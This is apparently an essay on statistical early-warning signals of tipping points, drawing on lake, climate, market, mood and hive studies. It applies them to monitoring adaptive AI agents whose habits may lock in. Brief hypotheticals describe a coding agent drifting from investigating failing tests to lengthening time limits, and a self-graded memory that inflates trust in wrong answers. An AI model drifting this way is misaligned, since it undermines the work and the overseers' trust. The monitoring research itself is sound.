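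The opinion groups of De Marzo and colleagues show how the formulas apply to language models. Linearizing their equation gives a recovery rate of 1 − β(1 − m²) per round, where a round is as many choices as there are agents. The rate reaches zero when the opposing bias h reaches the limit beyond which the group can no longer hold out against it. With β = 2, the rate falls from 0.83 to zero as the bias grows from zero to that limit. The noise, which comes from the element of chance in each agent's choice, also grows. Its variance is proportional to 1 − m², which increases sixfold over the same range as the majority shrinks. The group's opinion would therefore fluctuate more both because recovery slows and because the noise grows.

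Measuring both indicators helps to separate these causes, because autocorrelation does not depend on σ. If variance rises from 0.5 to 5 while autocorrelation stays at 0.37, then λ is still 1.0 per day and σ² has risen from 1 to 10. A coding agent might produce this pattern if its users started giving it more varied work. An analysis that assumes a single recovery rate drives both indicators cannot separate the causes this way. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) reports that models with this assumption tended to find rising autocorrelation in simulated series where only the variance had risen.

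### The moving-window procedure

In practice, an observer doesn't know λ and has to estimate how it changes from a single series of measurements. Dakos and colleagues described the usual procedure and demonstrated it on a simulated population under harvesting. They raised the harvest rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970.

They first cut the series off before the collapse and checked that the measurements were evenly spaced. Filling gaps by interpolation can create autocorrelation, because an interpolated point resembles its neighbors. They then subtracted a smoothed version of the series from the original. Without this step, a slow change in the average would make successive measurements look alike even if the recovery rate were constant. Finally, they computed each indicator inside a window of 485 points, half the length of the series, and moved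 the window forward one step at a time to produce a new series for each indicator.

Kendall's τ summarizes whether such a series rises. It compares every pair of values:

τ = (pairs in which the later value is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for a series that always rises, −1 for one that always falls and close to zero when there is no trend. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) attributes its popularity to its tolerance of outliers and of data that do not follow a bell curve. However, τ uses only the order of the values, so it is the same for a steady rise as for the accelerating rise the theory predicts.

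A high τ can also arise by chance. To test how often, Dakos and colleagues fitted a model with constant statistical properties to the detrended series, used it to generate 1,000 surrogate series, and computed τ for each. The original series had a τ of 0.944 for autocorrelation, and at most one surrogate in a thousand had a τ that high. For the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, about 7% of surrogates had a τ as high as the original's. That result would miss the usual 5% criterion, even though the simulated system was certainly heading for collapse.

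Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022) point out in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* that a p-value of 0.001 means only that a stationary process would be unlikely to produce the data. It does not mean that a transition is 99.9% likely, because something else that changes over time could have produced the trend.

### What bandwidth and window can do to the result

The bandwidth sets how closely the smoothed curve follows the data. If it is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations, and subtracting it removes the signal. In the harvesting simulation, Dakos and colleagues found that some narrow bandwidths turned the rising trend in standard deviation into a falling one. If the bandwidth is too wide, part of the slow trend stays in the data and inflates both indicators. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for bandwidths from 5 to 200 points and windows from 25% to 75% of the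 series, and autocorrelation rose under every combination.

Choosing the window length involves a similar trade-off. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one gives smooth estimates that respond late. A long window also exaggerates the trend, because neighboring windows share most of their data. If each window is half the length of the series, only two fit without overlapping, so a smooth curve of several hundred estimates may contain little more information than a single comparison of the two halves.

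Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu measured this effect with 400 simulated series in which nothing was changing. A τ that exceeded 90% of the results with windows of 5% of the series exceeded only 60% with windows of 50%. A fixed alarm level for τ is therefore meaningful only if the window length is also fixed. They recommend a modified Mann–Kendall test, which widens the range of τ expected by chance to allow for the overlap between windows. In their example, it agreed well with surrogate series and needed much less computation.

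Some researchers avoid choosing a window length by letting the window grow. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) computes each indicator from the start of the record up to the current day, after an initial period that gives the first estimates enough data. But because old measurements never drop out, a recent change affects the indicator less as the record gets longer.

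No choice of window makes up for a short series. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu also simulated 400 populations under slowly rising harvest and thinned each series from 20,000 observations to 2,000, 200 and 100. τ was usually positive, as it should be, with 2,000 or more observations, but was positive about as often as negative with 200 or fewer. This was a hard test because the harvest rate rose only from 0.6 to 1.1, and the collapse comes at 2.6. A system closer to its threshold would need less data.

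Forty daily measurements of an agent would still be very few. Split into two windows of 20, they give two estimates of autocorrelation, each with a chance error of about 0.2, so the difference between the estimates has an error of about 0.27. That error is larger than the 0.24 rise in autocorrelation in the table above, which occurs while the system covers three quarters of the distance to the threshold.

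### Flickering

All of this assumes that the system stays in one valley. Flickering, in which the system jumps repeatedly between two valleys, has a different cause. It requires two coexisting attractors and disturbances large enough to carry the system over the ridge between them.

The average waiting time between jumps is roughly proportional to e^(2ΔU/σ²), where ΔU is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, so it falls very steeply as the noise σ increases. In the two-valley equation with φ at zero, both valleys are equally deep and far from vanishing. The system crosses about once in 13,000 units of time when σ = 0.25, and about once in 100 when σ = 0.4. The recovery rate inside each valley is 2 in both cases, so the jumping begins without any slowing of recovery.

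Flickering also raises variance and autocorrelation. If the system spends a share p of its time in one valley and the valleys lie a distance d apart, the jumps add p(1 − p)d² to the variance. In the example with σ = 0.4, fluctuations within a valley have a variance of about 0.04, and jumping between valleys adds 1 if the system spends equal time in each. Autocorrelation is high because successive measurements usually fall in the same valley. But p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the variance falls again once the system spends most of its time in the second valley.

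Dakos and colleagues saw this rise and fall in a second simulation, with stronger noise and a slower increase in harvest over 10,000 steps. Visits to the collapsed state became more frequent after about step 2,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, although the population was still heading for permanent collapse. Autocorrelation stayed close to 1 and rose only slightly. An observer waiting for both indicators to climb steadily could have misread the last 2,000 steps as a recovery.

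A histogram of the measurements is often more informative. In a system with constant noise, the share of time p(x) spent near each value reveals the landscape U(x) through

U(x) = −(σ²/2) ln p(x) + constant

so a second peak in the histogram corresponds to a second valley. Dakos and colleagues used a method based on this relation, called potential analysis. For most of the flickering series it detected one state, and in the last 2,000 steps it detected several. They note that flickering is strictly speaking not an early warning, since the system has already changed state repeatedly. It does show that an alternative state exists before the system has settled there. For the coding agent, this would mean weeks in which it mostly looks for faults, interrupted by runs of sessions in which it lengthens nearly every time limit.

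Variance alone is a poor detector of flickering. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, simulated six systems that flickered before a transition. For comparison, they ran the same systems far from any transition, with a temporary increase in noise. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flickering series above a randomly chosen comparison series. Variance in a moving window scored about 0.5 in most systems, no better than chance. A neural network trained on simpler simulated series scored much higher on all six, presumably because it could use the pattern of the jumps as well as their size.

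Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, can change under either mechanism. Near a threshold, the slope towards the ridge is gentler than the slope on the other side, so excursions towards the ridge last longer and the distribution grows a tail in that direction. The sign of the change depends on whether the alternative state lies above or below the current one. In the first harvesting simulation of Dakos and colleagues, skewness moved in the expected direction, but the trend was no stronger than chance would produce.

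### Forecasting from variance alone

Kendall's τ cannot distinguish a system that is losing stability from one that is only getting noisier. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that had no threshold and whose variance grew linearly. Its average τ was 0.87, higher than the 0.78 of a two-valley system that was approaching a threshold.

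Masuda's alternative, TIPMOC, relies on the shape of the rise. Close to a fold, variance grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance, so its curve bends upwards. If u is the slowly changing condition, TIPMOC fits

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

and compares the fit with that of a straight line. It gives an alarm when the curve fits clearly better at three successive values of u, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The fitted u_c is a forecast of where the threshold lies. Autocorrelation cannot replace variance here, because it never exceeds 1 and so has no such divergence.

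In simulations of several systems with a threshold, TIPMOC detected between 93% and 100% of the approaching transitions. It gave no false alarms in 200 runs of two systems without a threshold. Its forecasts of where the threshold lay were much less reliable. With white noise, between 21% and 91% of the forecasts, depending on the system, missed the true threshold by no more than a tenth of the total distance. When each disturbance resembled the one before it, TIPMOC still detected transitions, but its forecasts became very scattered. Masuda did not apply the method to real data and notes that experimental evidence for diverging variance is limited.

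Masuda used 100 measurements at each value of u, taken after the system had settled, and at least eight values of u before the first comparison. That much data is hard to collect from an agent that changes its own conditions. If u is the number of notes that favor a habit, every session may add another, so u may never stay constant for 100 measurements.

### What the theory assumes

Some systems shift abruptly without slowing down and others slow down without an abrupt shift, as Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, emphasize. For a system that is approaching a bifurcation, the two formulas hold under four conditions:

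- The outside condition changes slowly compared with the system's recovery, and the random disturbances vary quickly compared with it.
- The disturbances are small, constant in strength and independent from one moment to the next.
- The system stays close to its attractor.
- The measured variable registers movement in the direction in which stability is weakening.

Clarke and colleagues tested how slowly outside conditions must change for the indicators to work. They measured this with ε, the system's response time divided by the time over which the outside condition changes. They simulated thousands of series with an approaching threshold and thousands without, using windows from 1% to 99% of the series. The indicators had skill when ε was below about 0.1 with the best window, but a badly chosen window sometimes required ε below 0.01. Even with the best window, a habit that takes a week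 to recover from a disturbance would have to lose its stability over at least ten weeks. The condition also becomes harder to meet near the threshold, because recovery takes longer there.

In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) used an electric current to heat a wire mesh inside a one-meter air duct until the air broke into loud, self-sustaining oscillation. They repeated this while raising the voltage at different rates. The faster the voltage rose, the less warning they had, and at very fast rates there might have been no time to act. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillation in the runs they compared. Variance began to rise almost when the oscillation started, although the formulas tie both statistics to the same recovery rate.

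Using these indicators means assuming that the noise is small, constant and independent. The indicators have to rise before a chance jump over the ridge. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe this as a race against the clock, because the average wait for such a jump shortens as the threshold approaches. Disturbances that resemble the previous ones cause a different error, making recovery look slower than it is. Suppose an agent's true carry-over a is 0.37, but its tasks come in runs, so that each day's disturbance retains 60% of the previous day's. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.79, as if the recovery rate had dropped from 1.0 to 0.23 per day. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) describes two remedies: modeling the noise explicitly, or fitting a model that uses several earlier measurements instead of one.

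The straight-line approximation fails far from the attractor x\*. A newly deployed agent with an empty memory may still be moving towards its first stable habits, and its statistics then describe that movement. Regular cycles cause a related problem, because the system follows a moving target instead of resting at a point. Suerhoff and colleagues deal with this by computing the indicators within each cycle and comparing them across cycles. An agent whose work changes with a company's monthly releases might need the same treatment.

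*Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* gives three requirements for a single measured variable to provide early warning. One pattern of deviation must recover clearly more slowly than all the others, the disturbances must excite it, and the variable must respond to it. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) likewise warns that a poorly chosen variable can mask the signal. If the coding agent is losing its habit of looking for faults, the share of failing tests it investigates would show the change, but the politeness of its messages probably would not.

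## How the indicators have performed in lakes, climate, markets and moods

A shallow lake can stay clear, with plants covering its bed, or turn murky and full of algae. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* ranks shallow lakes first among the ecosystems in which to expect critical slowing down. Researchers can also test the theory by pushing a whole lake towards a shift while leaving a neighboring lake undisturbed for comparison, which is impossible with an ocean or a stock market.

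### Lakes that researchers pushed

Small fish dominated the food web in Peter Lake, in the northern United States. They ate zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) slowly added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, to change this. They added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009 to the 39 already there. The bass bred, and by late summer 2009 the lake also held about 1,280 young ones. The researchers added none to a nearby lake that bass already dominated, and used it as a reference because any effect of the weather would appear in both lakes.

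The team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, and computed each indicator from the previous 28 daily values. Variance in Peter Lake was high for most of the 2009 season. The estimated recovery rate stayed near zero for most of July, and autocorrelation came close to 1. Both signs reappeared in 2010 and lasted until late July. By mid-August Peter Lake resembled the reference lake in its small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

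Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the warning came more than a year before the shift was complete. But the food web was already reorganizing when the signals appeared, so a manager who wanted to keep the old food web would have had less time to act than that figure suggests. The experiment did not test whether acting at that point would have reversed the change.

The researchers describe their conditions as ideal for detection because the push was slow compared with both the plankton's response and the rate of sampling. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

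A later experiment, led by Michael Pace, tested a response to the alarm. The researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake and stopped when its statistics crossed limits set in advance. According to the University of Virginia, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, and algae then fell to levels similar to those in a lake that had received no nutrients. A third lake, which kept receiving nutrients, developed a large bloom. Of these studies, this one comes closest to giving the operator of an AI agent what they would want, which is an alarm, a correction and a return to the earlier state. The correction worked because the researchers controlled the supply of added nutrients and could stop it at once.

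*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* combined another fertilization experiment with earlier ones to count both true and false alarms. The standard deviation in a moving window triggered alarms 2.5 to 8.3 times as often in lakes approaching a bloom as in lakes that were not. Autocorrelation did not produce a higher rate of true alarms than false ones for any measured variable.

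The standard deviation's success is harder to interpret because autocorrelation failed, and slower recovery should raise both. But fluctuations in algae also tend to grow as the algae become more abundant, so the standard deviation may have risen partly because a bloom was already building up. A rise from that cause can still be a useful warning, but it is not evidence that the lake was losing stability.

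The choice of variable and alarm rule also matters. Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied eight US lakes in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*. Statistics computed from metabolism, the rates at which a lake's organisms produce and consume organic matter, detected 86% of blooms, but the main warnings came from variables that sensors measured directly, particularly water temperature and chlorophyll. A fixed-threshold alarm detected more blooms than Kendall's τ, gave longer notice and produced fewer false alarms.

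### Lakes that shifted on their own

Most lakes have no daily chlorophyll measurements from before their shift, so Rong Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state*, studied the mud of Lake Erhai in China. The mud preserves the glassy shells of algae called diatoms, which record the species that lived in the lake at different times. The mix of species changed abruptly around 2001, as the lake became overloaded with nutrients (eutrophic). Variance had started to rise 10 to 30 years earlier, while autocorrelation and skewness fell.

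Critical slowing down would have raised autocorrelation, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the lake had flickered between two states. Flickering can also raise autocorrelation, as it did in the simulated fish population described earlier, but only if the system is usually in the same state from one measurement to the next. When a lake switches states back and forth in the time between sediment samples, neighboring samples differ and autocorrelation falls.

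Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, objected that the result may reflect how the data were processed more than the diatoms. In a sediment core, deep mud is more compressed than recent mud, so a deep slice covers more years than a recent slice of the same thickness and averages out more of the variation. Variance can then appear to rise towards the present even if the lake's behavior never changed. Wang and colleagues published a reply, but a single core with one transition provides little evidence to settle the dispute.

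O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (*Nature Communications*), studied plankton in nine lakes with long monitoring records. They first checked which abrupt changes were critical transitions. To qualify, plankton had to shift abruptly in response to a gradual change in temperature and nutrients, fall into two distinct states and show signs of hysteresis. Counting plant and animal plankton separately gave 18 cases, and only four qualified. No lake had both kinds qualify, so a lake could seem to tip or not depending on which kind the observer counted.

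The researchers then tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They chose the detrending method that worked best on the transitioning lakes, a choice that favored the indicators. The table gives the estimated probability of a correct classification, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| One series, growing window | 0.57 | 0.67 |
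| Several series combined, growing window | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| EWSNet, a neural network | about 0.41 | about 0.41 |

The best of these results, 0.71, had a 95% credible interval of 0.47 to 0.87, which includes chance. The probability for yearly data was only 0.29 with the classic moving window and a single series.

One version of EWSNet flagged 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition, but also 80% of those that did not. On a set of 44 series that led to a transition and 242 that did not, it would give about 40 true alarms and 194 false ones. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of a transition from 15% to 17%.

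These lakes may still have slowed down before they shifted. The median record before a transition covered 17 years, so a typical yearly series had only 17 points, far too few to estimate a change in autocorrelation. Most series also followed a single genus of plankton, which may not respond to the lake's loss of stability. O'Brien and colleagues show that the records available to lake managers rarely reveal an approaching transition, and that the theory doesn't apply to many abrupt changes.

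### The Atlantic overturning circulation

In the Atlantic, warm, salty surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The current carries the salt that makes northern water dense enough to sink, so a weaker current brings less salt and weakens further. This feedback is a physical reason to expect two stable states. But direct measurements of the circulation cover only about 20 years, so studies of its stability use fingerprints, which are sea-surface temperatures or salinities that vary with the strength of the flow.

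Niklas Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, found significant warning signals in eight indirect measures of the circulation, drawn from across the Atlantic. He estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows for correlation between successive disturbances, and concluded that the circulation may have moved close to a critical transition over the past century.

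Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated when the circulation would collapse. Using sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020, they estimated 2057, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095.

A forecast of this kind relies on the square-root relation between the recovery rate λ and the distance to a fold. If outside conditions change at a steady pace, λ² falls along a straight line, and extending the line to zero gives the date when the attractor disappears. For example, if λ² was 1.0 in 1950 and 0.5 in 2000, the line reaches zero in 2050. If the true value for 2000 was 0.4, the date moves to 2033, and if it was 0.6, to 2075.

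Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that the trend will continue to a tipping point. The outside condition may level off or reverse, or the system may still be too far from the threshold for the straight line to apply. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) varied the data and assumptions behind the Atlantic forecast in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* and got estimated tipping dates from 2050 to 8065.

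Correctly estimating when the circulation will pass its threshold would not tell us when it will collapse. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites simulations by Kim and colleagues in which the circulation collapsed up to 1,300 years after passing its threshold. It also reports the objection that red noise (disturbances with a long memory) or unrelated changes in outside conditions could produce the warning signals even when no bifurcation is approaching.

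The speed of climate change creates a further difficulty. Clarke and colleagues estimate that the Atlantic circulation responds over 15 to 300 years and that warming changes conditions over 50 years, a ratio of 0.3 to 6. These estimates are rough, but even the lowest ratio is three times the limit of about 0.1 that they found in their simulations. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) found that when conditions changed quickly in a simplified model of the circulation, the usual indicators also gave alarms in runs that did not end in collapse.

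The Atlantic circulation may also fail in parts. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, modeled two regions of sinking water that shut down one after the other. Before these shutdowns, different variables showed different trends, so an observer could hardly tell whether a partial or a full collapse was coming, or when.

Part of the dispute is about the measurements. Ships took few readings in the nineteenth century, so researchers estimate the missing values. In *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints of the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (2023), Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that filling gaps this way can create false signs of critical slowing down, but the signs in the North Atlantic remained significant after they accounted for this effect.

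*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2026) compared observations with simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 climate models. The observations show critical slowing down in a temperature fingerprint of the circulation, but none of the simulations do. Because no other process in the models produces such a signal, Boers infers that the real circulation is probably changing, perhaps by losing stability. This inference assumes that the models contain every process that could mimic the signal. The signal could also be a measurement error, since the simulations don't have the gaps in ship readings that affect the observations.

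In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to assess the evidence. According to the workshop report by MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, they broadly agreed that the Atlantic circulation will weaken as the planet warms but disagreed about whether it already has. They judged statistical warning signals "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, citing false positives and the need for a deeper physical understanding. Even skeptics accept that the indicators have risen in some fingerprints, so the dispute is now mainly about what the signals mean.

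### Stock markets

Financial markets have long daily records and several well-known crashes. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions, yet Rising Variability Could Signal Systemic Risk*, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined three US and two European stock indices before major crashes of the past century. Variance rose strongly before the crashes, but autocorrelation did not show the increase that critical slowing down would produce.

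This pattern points to stronger disturbances rather than slower recovery. Guttal and colleagues used a simple model to show how disturbances could grow until one causes a crash, without the market losing any stability beforehand. Rising variance still gives some warning in such a case, but they caution that it can give false alarms, because markets often become turbulent and then calm down again.

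Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang (2019) reached a partly different result in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* They found evidence of slowing down before the crash of October 1987, but mixed evidence before later crises. The two studies differ in which crashes they chose and how they treated the data, and either difference can change a trend in autocorrelation. Unlike a lake experiment, a market also has no control that could show how the indicators would have behaved without a crash.

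### Moods

A person's mood is the most similar of these systems to an agent's persona. It varies from hour to hour around a typical level, and an episode of depression can outlast the event that triggered it. Researchers also measure mood much as they would probe an agent, by repeatedly asking the same questions.

Marieke Wichers and colleagues (2016), in *Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression*, followed a 57-year-old man with a history of depression who was coming off an antidepressant. His dose fell gradually over eight weeks, and he did not know when the reduction began. He rated his moods up to ten times a day, giving 1,478 ratings over 239 days. About four weeks after the dose reached zero, his depressive symptoms rose abruptly. Autocorrelation, variance and the strength of the links between different moods had all increased beforehand.

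The study had frequent measurements and a slow, known cause, like the experiment in Peter Lake. But it covered one person and one relapse, with no comparison case. The indicators might have risen the same way in someone who gave up the drug and stayed well.

The rating scale may also have contributed to the result. On a scale from 1 to 7, the variance cannot exceed (μ − 1)(7 − μ), where μ is the average rating. If a patient nearly always gives "I feel down" a 1, for an average of 1.2, the variance can be at most 1.2. If his average rises to 2, the limit rises to 5. Variance can therefore grow because the patient already feels worse, even if he recovers from a bad hour as quickly as before. The same would apply to a probe that scores an agent's behavior on a short scale.

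In 2024, Marieke Helmich and colleagues published a critical review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, titled *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*. Results from larger groups of patients were mixed, with both missed relapses and false alarms. The reviewers also questioned whether the theory's assumptions hold for mental illness, since some people deteriorate gradually rather than suddenly and others have no steady mood to return to. They advised against using the signals in treatment until researchers resolve these problems.

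### Detectable and actionable signals

A signal is detectable if the data show the rise that theory predicts before a shift. It is actionable if it also gives someone a good reason to intervene. For that, the rise must be clearly less common in systems that are not about to shift, and it must come early enough for an available remedy to work.

The honey bee study from November 2026, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested this difference directly. The researchers first analyzed three models of a bee colony. In these models, the colony shrinks as the death rate of foraging bees rises, and at a critical death rate its only stable size is zero. Recovery slows as the death rate nears this value, so the theory applies in principle.

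In simulations of one of these models, a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling rate. A signal became detectable only with about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates, far longer than a colony usually has. The signal is hard to detect because the recovery rate fell only from 0.078 to 0.056 per day over the range of death rates tested, which raises the autocorrelation of daily measurements from 0.925 to 0.946. An estimate from one year of data has a chance error of about 0.02, about as large as that rise.

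The field data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. The beekeepers treated five against a parasitic mite and left five untreated. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep a healthy hive close to 35 °C in summer, so temperature seemed a promising measure of a colony's strength.

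Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as expected, but they rose in healthy hives too. The table gives each indicator's AUC for telling failing hives from healthy ones.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only ten hives, such scores vary by about 0.2 around 0.5 by chance alone, so none of them clearly differs from guessing. The simple average did best, but the sample is too small to show that it is better.

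The researchers also worked out when an alarm based on average temperature would have gone off, using the threshold that best separated healthy hives from infested ones. With daily averages, it went off in all five healthy hives and missed two of the infested ones. With the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten hives. The alarm went off on September 14 in one infested hive and on September 15 in one healthy hive.

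Several problems weakened the indicators. Temperature did not follow colony strength closely, and in some hives it stayed steady for weeks while the number of bees fell. Most of the temperature fluctuation was red noise, which made recovery look slow from the start and left little room for autocorrelation to rise. The death rate may also have changed too quickly for the theory to apply.

The researchers still see a possible use for an imperfect alarm that comes a month early, because a beekeeper could take preventive action. Its usefulness depends on how burdensome that action is. Treating a healthy hive for mites is a small burden compared with losing a colony. Having a person read through an agent's notes is a similarly small burden, but restoring an old checkpoint after every false alarm would be a much larger one.

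### What the successful cases had in common

The table sets out the conditions in each case.

| Case | Cause of the shift | Measurements | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass added to a lake | Known, applied slowly | Daily or more often, three summers | Reference lake | Clear warning |
| Nutrients added to lakes | Known, applied slowly | Frequent | Reference lakes | Warning from variance, little from autocorrelation |
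| Nine monitored lakes | Inferred afterwards | Monthly or yearly, median 17 years | Series with no transition | Close to chance |
| Atlantic circulation | Known in outline, changing fast | Indirect, about 150 years | Climate models | Signal found, meaning disputed |
| Stock crashes | Disputed | Daily prices | None | Rising variance, little slowing down |
| One patient's relapse | Known, applied slowly | About six ratings a day | None | Warning, but a single case |
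| Bee colonies | Known, speed uncertain | Every 20 minutes, indirect | Treated hives | Close to chance |

The hives had some of the densest data and one of the worst results, so frequent measurement was not enough on its own. The lake experiments also had a slowly applied cause, a variable that responded directly to the change and a reference lake that exposed false alarms. Their results are the most trustworthy because the researchers chose the lakes before anything happened, whereas retrospective studies start from cases already known to have crashed or collapsed.

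An operator could fairly easily get dense data and a reference for an adaptive agent by logging every action and running a second copy with its memory switched off. A slow cause is harder to count on. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, both Sonnet models changed their behavior after a single session of notes, whereas the lake researchers added bass in small batches over two summers.

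## Which routes to lock-in would give a warning

Premise 1 requires an adaptive agent's present behavior to weaken gradually before it gives way, as the food web in Peter Lake did. An agent could also become locked in by routes without this weakening. Some would give no warning, and others would make the usual statistics fall.

### A memory that grades itself

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured a self-reinforcing loop in an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved its four most similar past attempts and their grades, then wrote a new query. The same language model graded the new attempt without seeing the correct answer, and the agent stored the attempt with its grade. The agent worked through the 1,534 questions in BIRD, a public benchmark.

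A passing grade marks an attempt as trusted, and later attempts tend to imitate it. The grader passed 90% of correct queries (its sensitivity, s) but also 76% of wrong ones (its leniency, ℓ). Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. In the researchers' model, the agent's error rate rises with p:

e(p) = e₀ + κp, up to a maximum of 1

Here e₀ is the error rate with a clean memory and κ is the memory-to-behavior coupling. Regression on the BIRD records gave e₀ = 0.32 and κ = 0.38. Among new attempts that receive a passing grade, the wrong share is

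q(p) = e(p)ℓ / [e(p)ℓ + (1 − e(p))s]

The top line counts wrong answers that pass, and the bottom line counts all answers that pass. The memory is at rest when q(p) = p. How it responds to a small disturbance depends on the slope of q at that point, here called the loop slope:

loop slope = κℓs / [e(p)(ℓ − s) + s]²

If the loop slope is 0.38 and a bad day raises p by 0.10, the next batch of trusted entries is too high by only 0.038, and the disturbance dies out. The resting state is stable as long as the slope is below 1.

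With the measured values, p settles at 0.45, so nearly half of what this agent trusts is wrong. But the loop slope is 0.38, which is far from a tipping point, so a sound early-warning statistic should not give a warning. The agent even did slightly better with the memory, answering 54.0% of questions correctly compared with 52.4% without it.

Asadolahi and colleagues observed a wrong share of 0.42, close to the predicted 0.45, whereas the same formulas with κ = 0 give 0.28. This match is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because the agent's 46% error rate and the two grading rates together give a wrong share of 0.42 by arithmetic, whatever caused the errors. The loop explains why the error rate was 46% and not 32%, but the researchers estimated e₀ and κ from the same run.

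The coupling is uncertain too. It was between 0.32 and 0.40 at each of three levels of question difficulty, so hard questions alone do not explain it. But a confusingly organized database could cause errors in both the earlier attempts and the new one, which would inflate κ. The straight line also overestimates the error rate when everything retrieved is wrong, predicting 0.70 when the observed rate was 0.61. A second version of the agent provides more direct evidence that bad memories do harm. This version withdrew trust from attempts with signs of failure, such as queries that crashed or returned nothing, and answered 56.9% of questions correctly.

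### What happens as the coupling rises

In their appendix on these measurements, Asadolahi and colleagues place the BIRD agent in the stable regime and predict that agents with a larger κ would cross the stability threshold, after which the memory would become entirely wrong. Solving their formulas for larger κ at the measured ℓ and s, however, shows that the stable state never disappears. Instead, the wrong share rises continuously, reaching 1 at κ = 0.68, where the loop slope is still only about 0.8.

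A stricter grader changes this. In a separate test on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its own wrong answers. The table compares the two levels of leniency, with e₀ and s unchanged. The figures are calculated from the model, not measured, and the second case is only an illustration because it combines values from two different tasks.

| κ | Wrong share, ℓ = 0.76 | Loop slope, ℓ = 0.76 | Wrong share (lower state), ℓ = 0.31 | Loop slope, ℓ = 0.31 | Border between basins, ℓ = 0.31 |
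|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.24 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.33 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | none |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

With the strict grader, a second stable state, in which every trusted memory is wrong, appears when the coupling κ reaches 0.68. The lower state remains stable until κ reaches 0.853. At that point it meets the border between the basins at a wrong share of about 0.44, the loop slope reaches 1, and the memory moves all the way to the second state. The model has hysteresis, because the memory can return only if κ falls below 0.68.

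The better grader produces the more abrupt collapse. A lenient grader lets errors into the memory from the start, and each increase in κ adds some more. A strict grader keeps most errors out as long as the agent also produces plenty of correct answers. Once correct answers become rare, the few errors that slip through make up most of what enters the memory. Two stable states can coexist only if ℓ is below (1 − e₀)s, which is 0.61 here, and near that limit they coexist only in a tiny range. With ℓ = 0.54, the figure for GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions, the range is 0.680 to 0.687.

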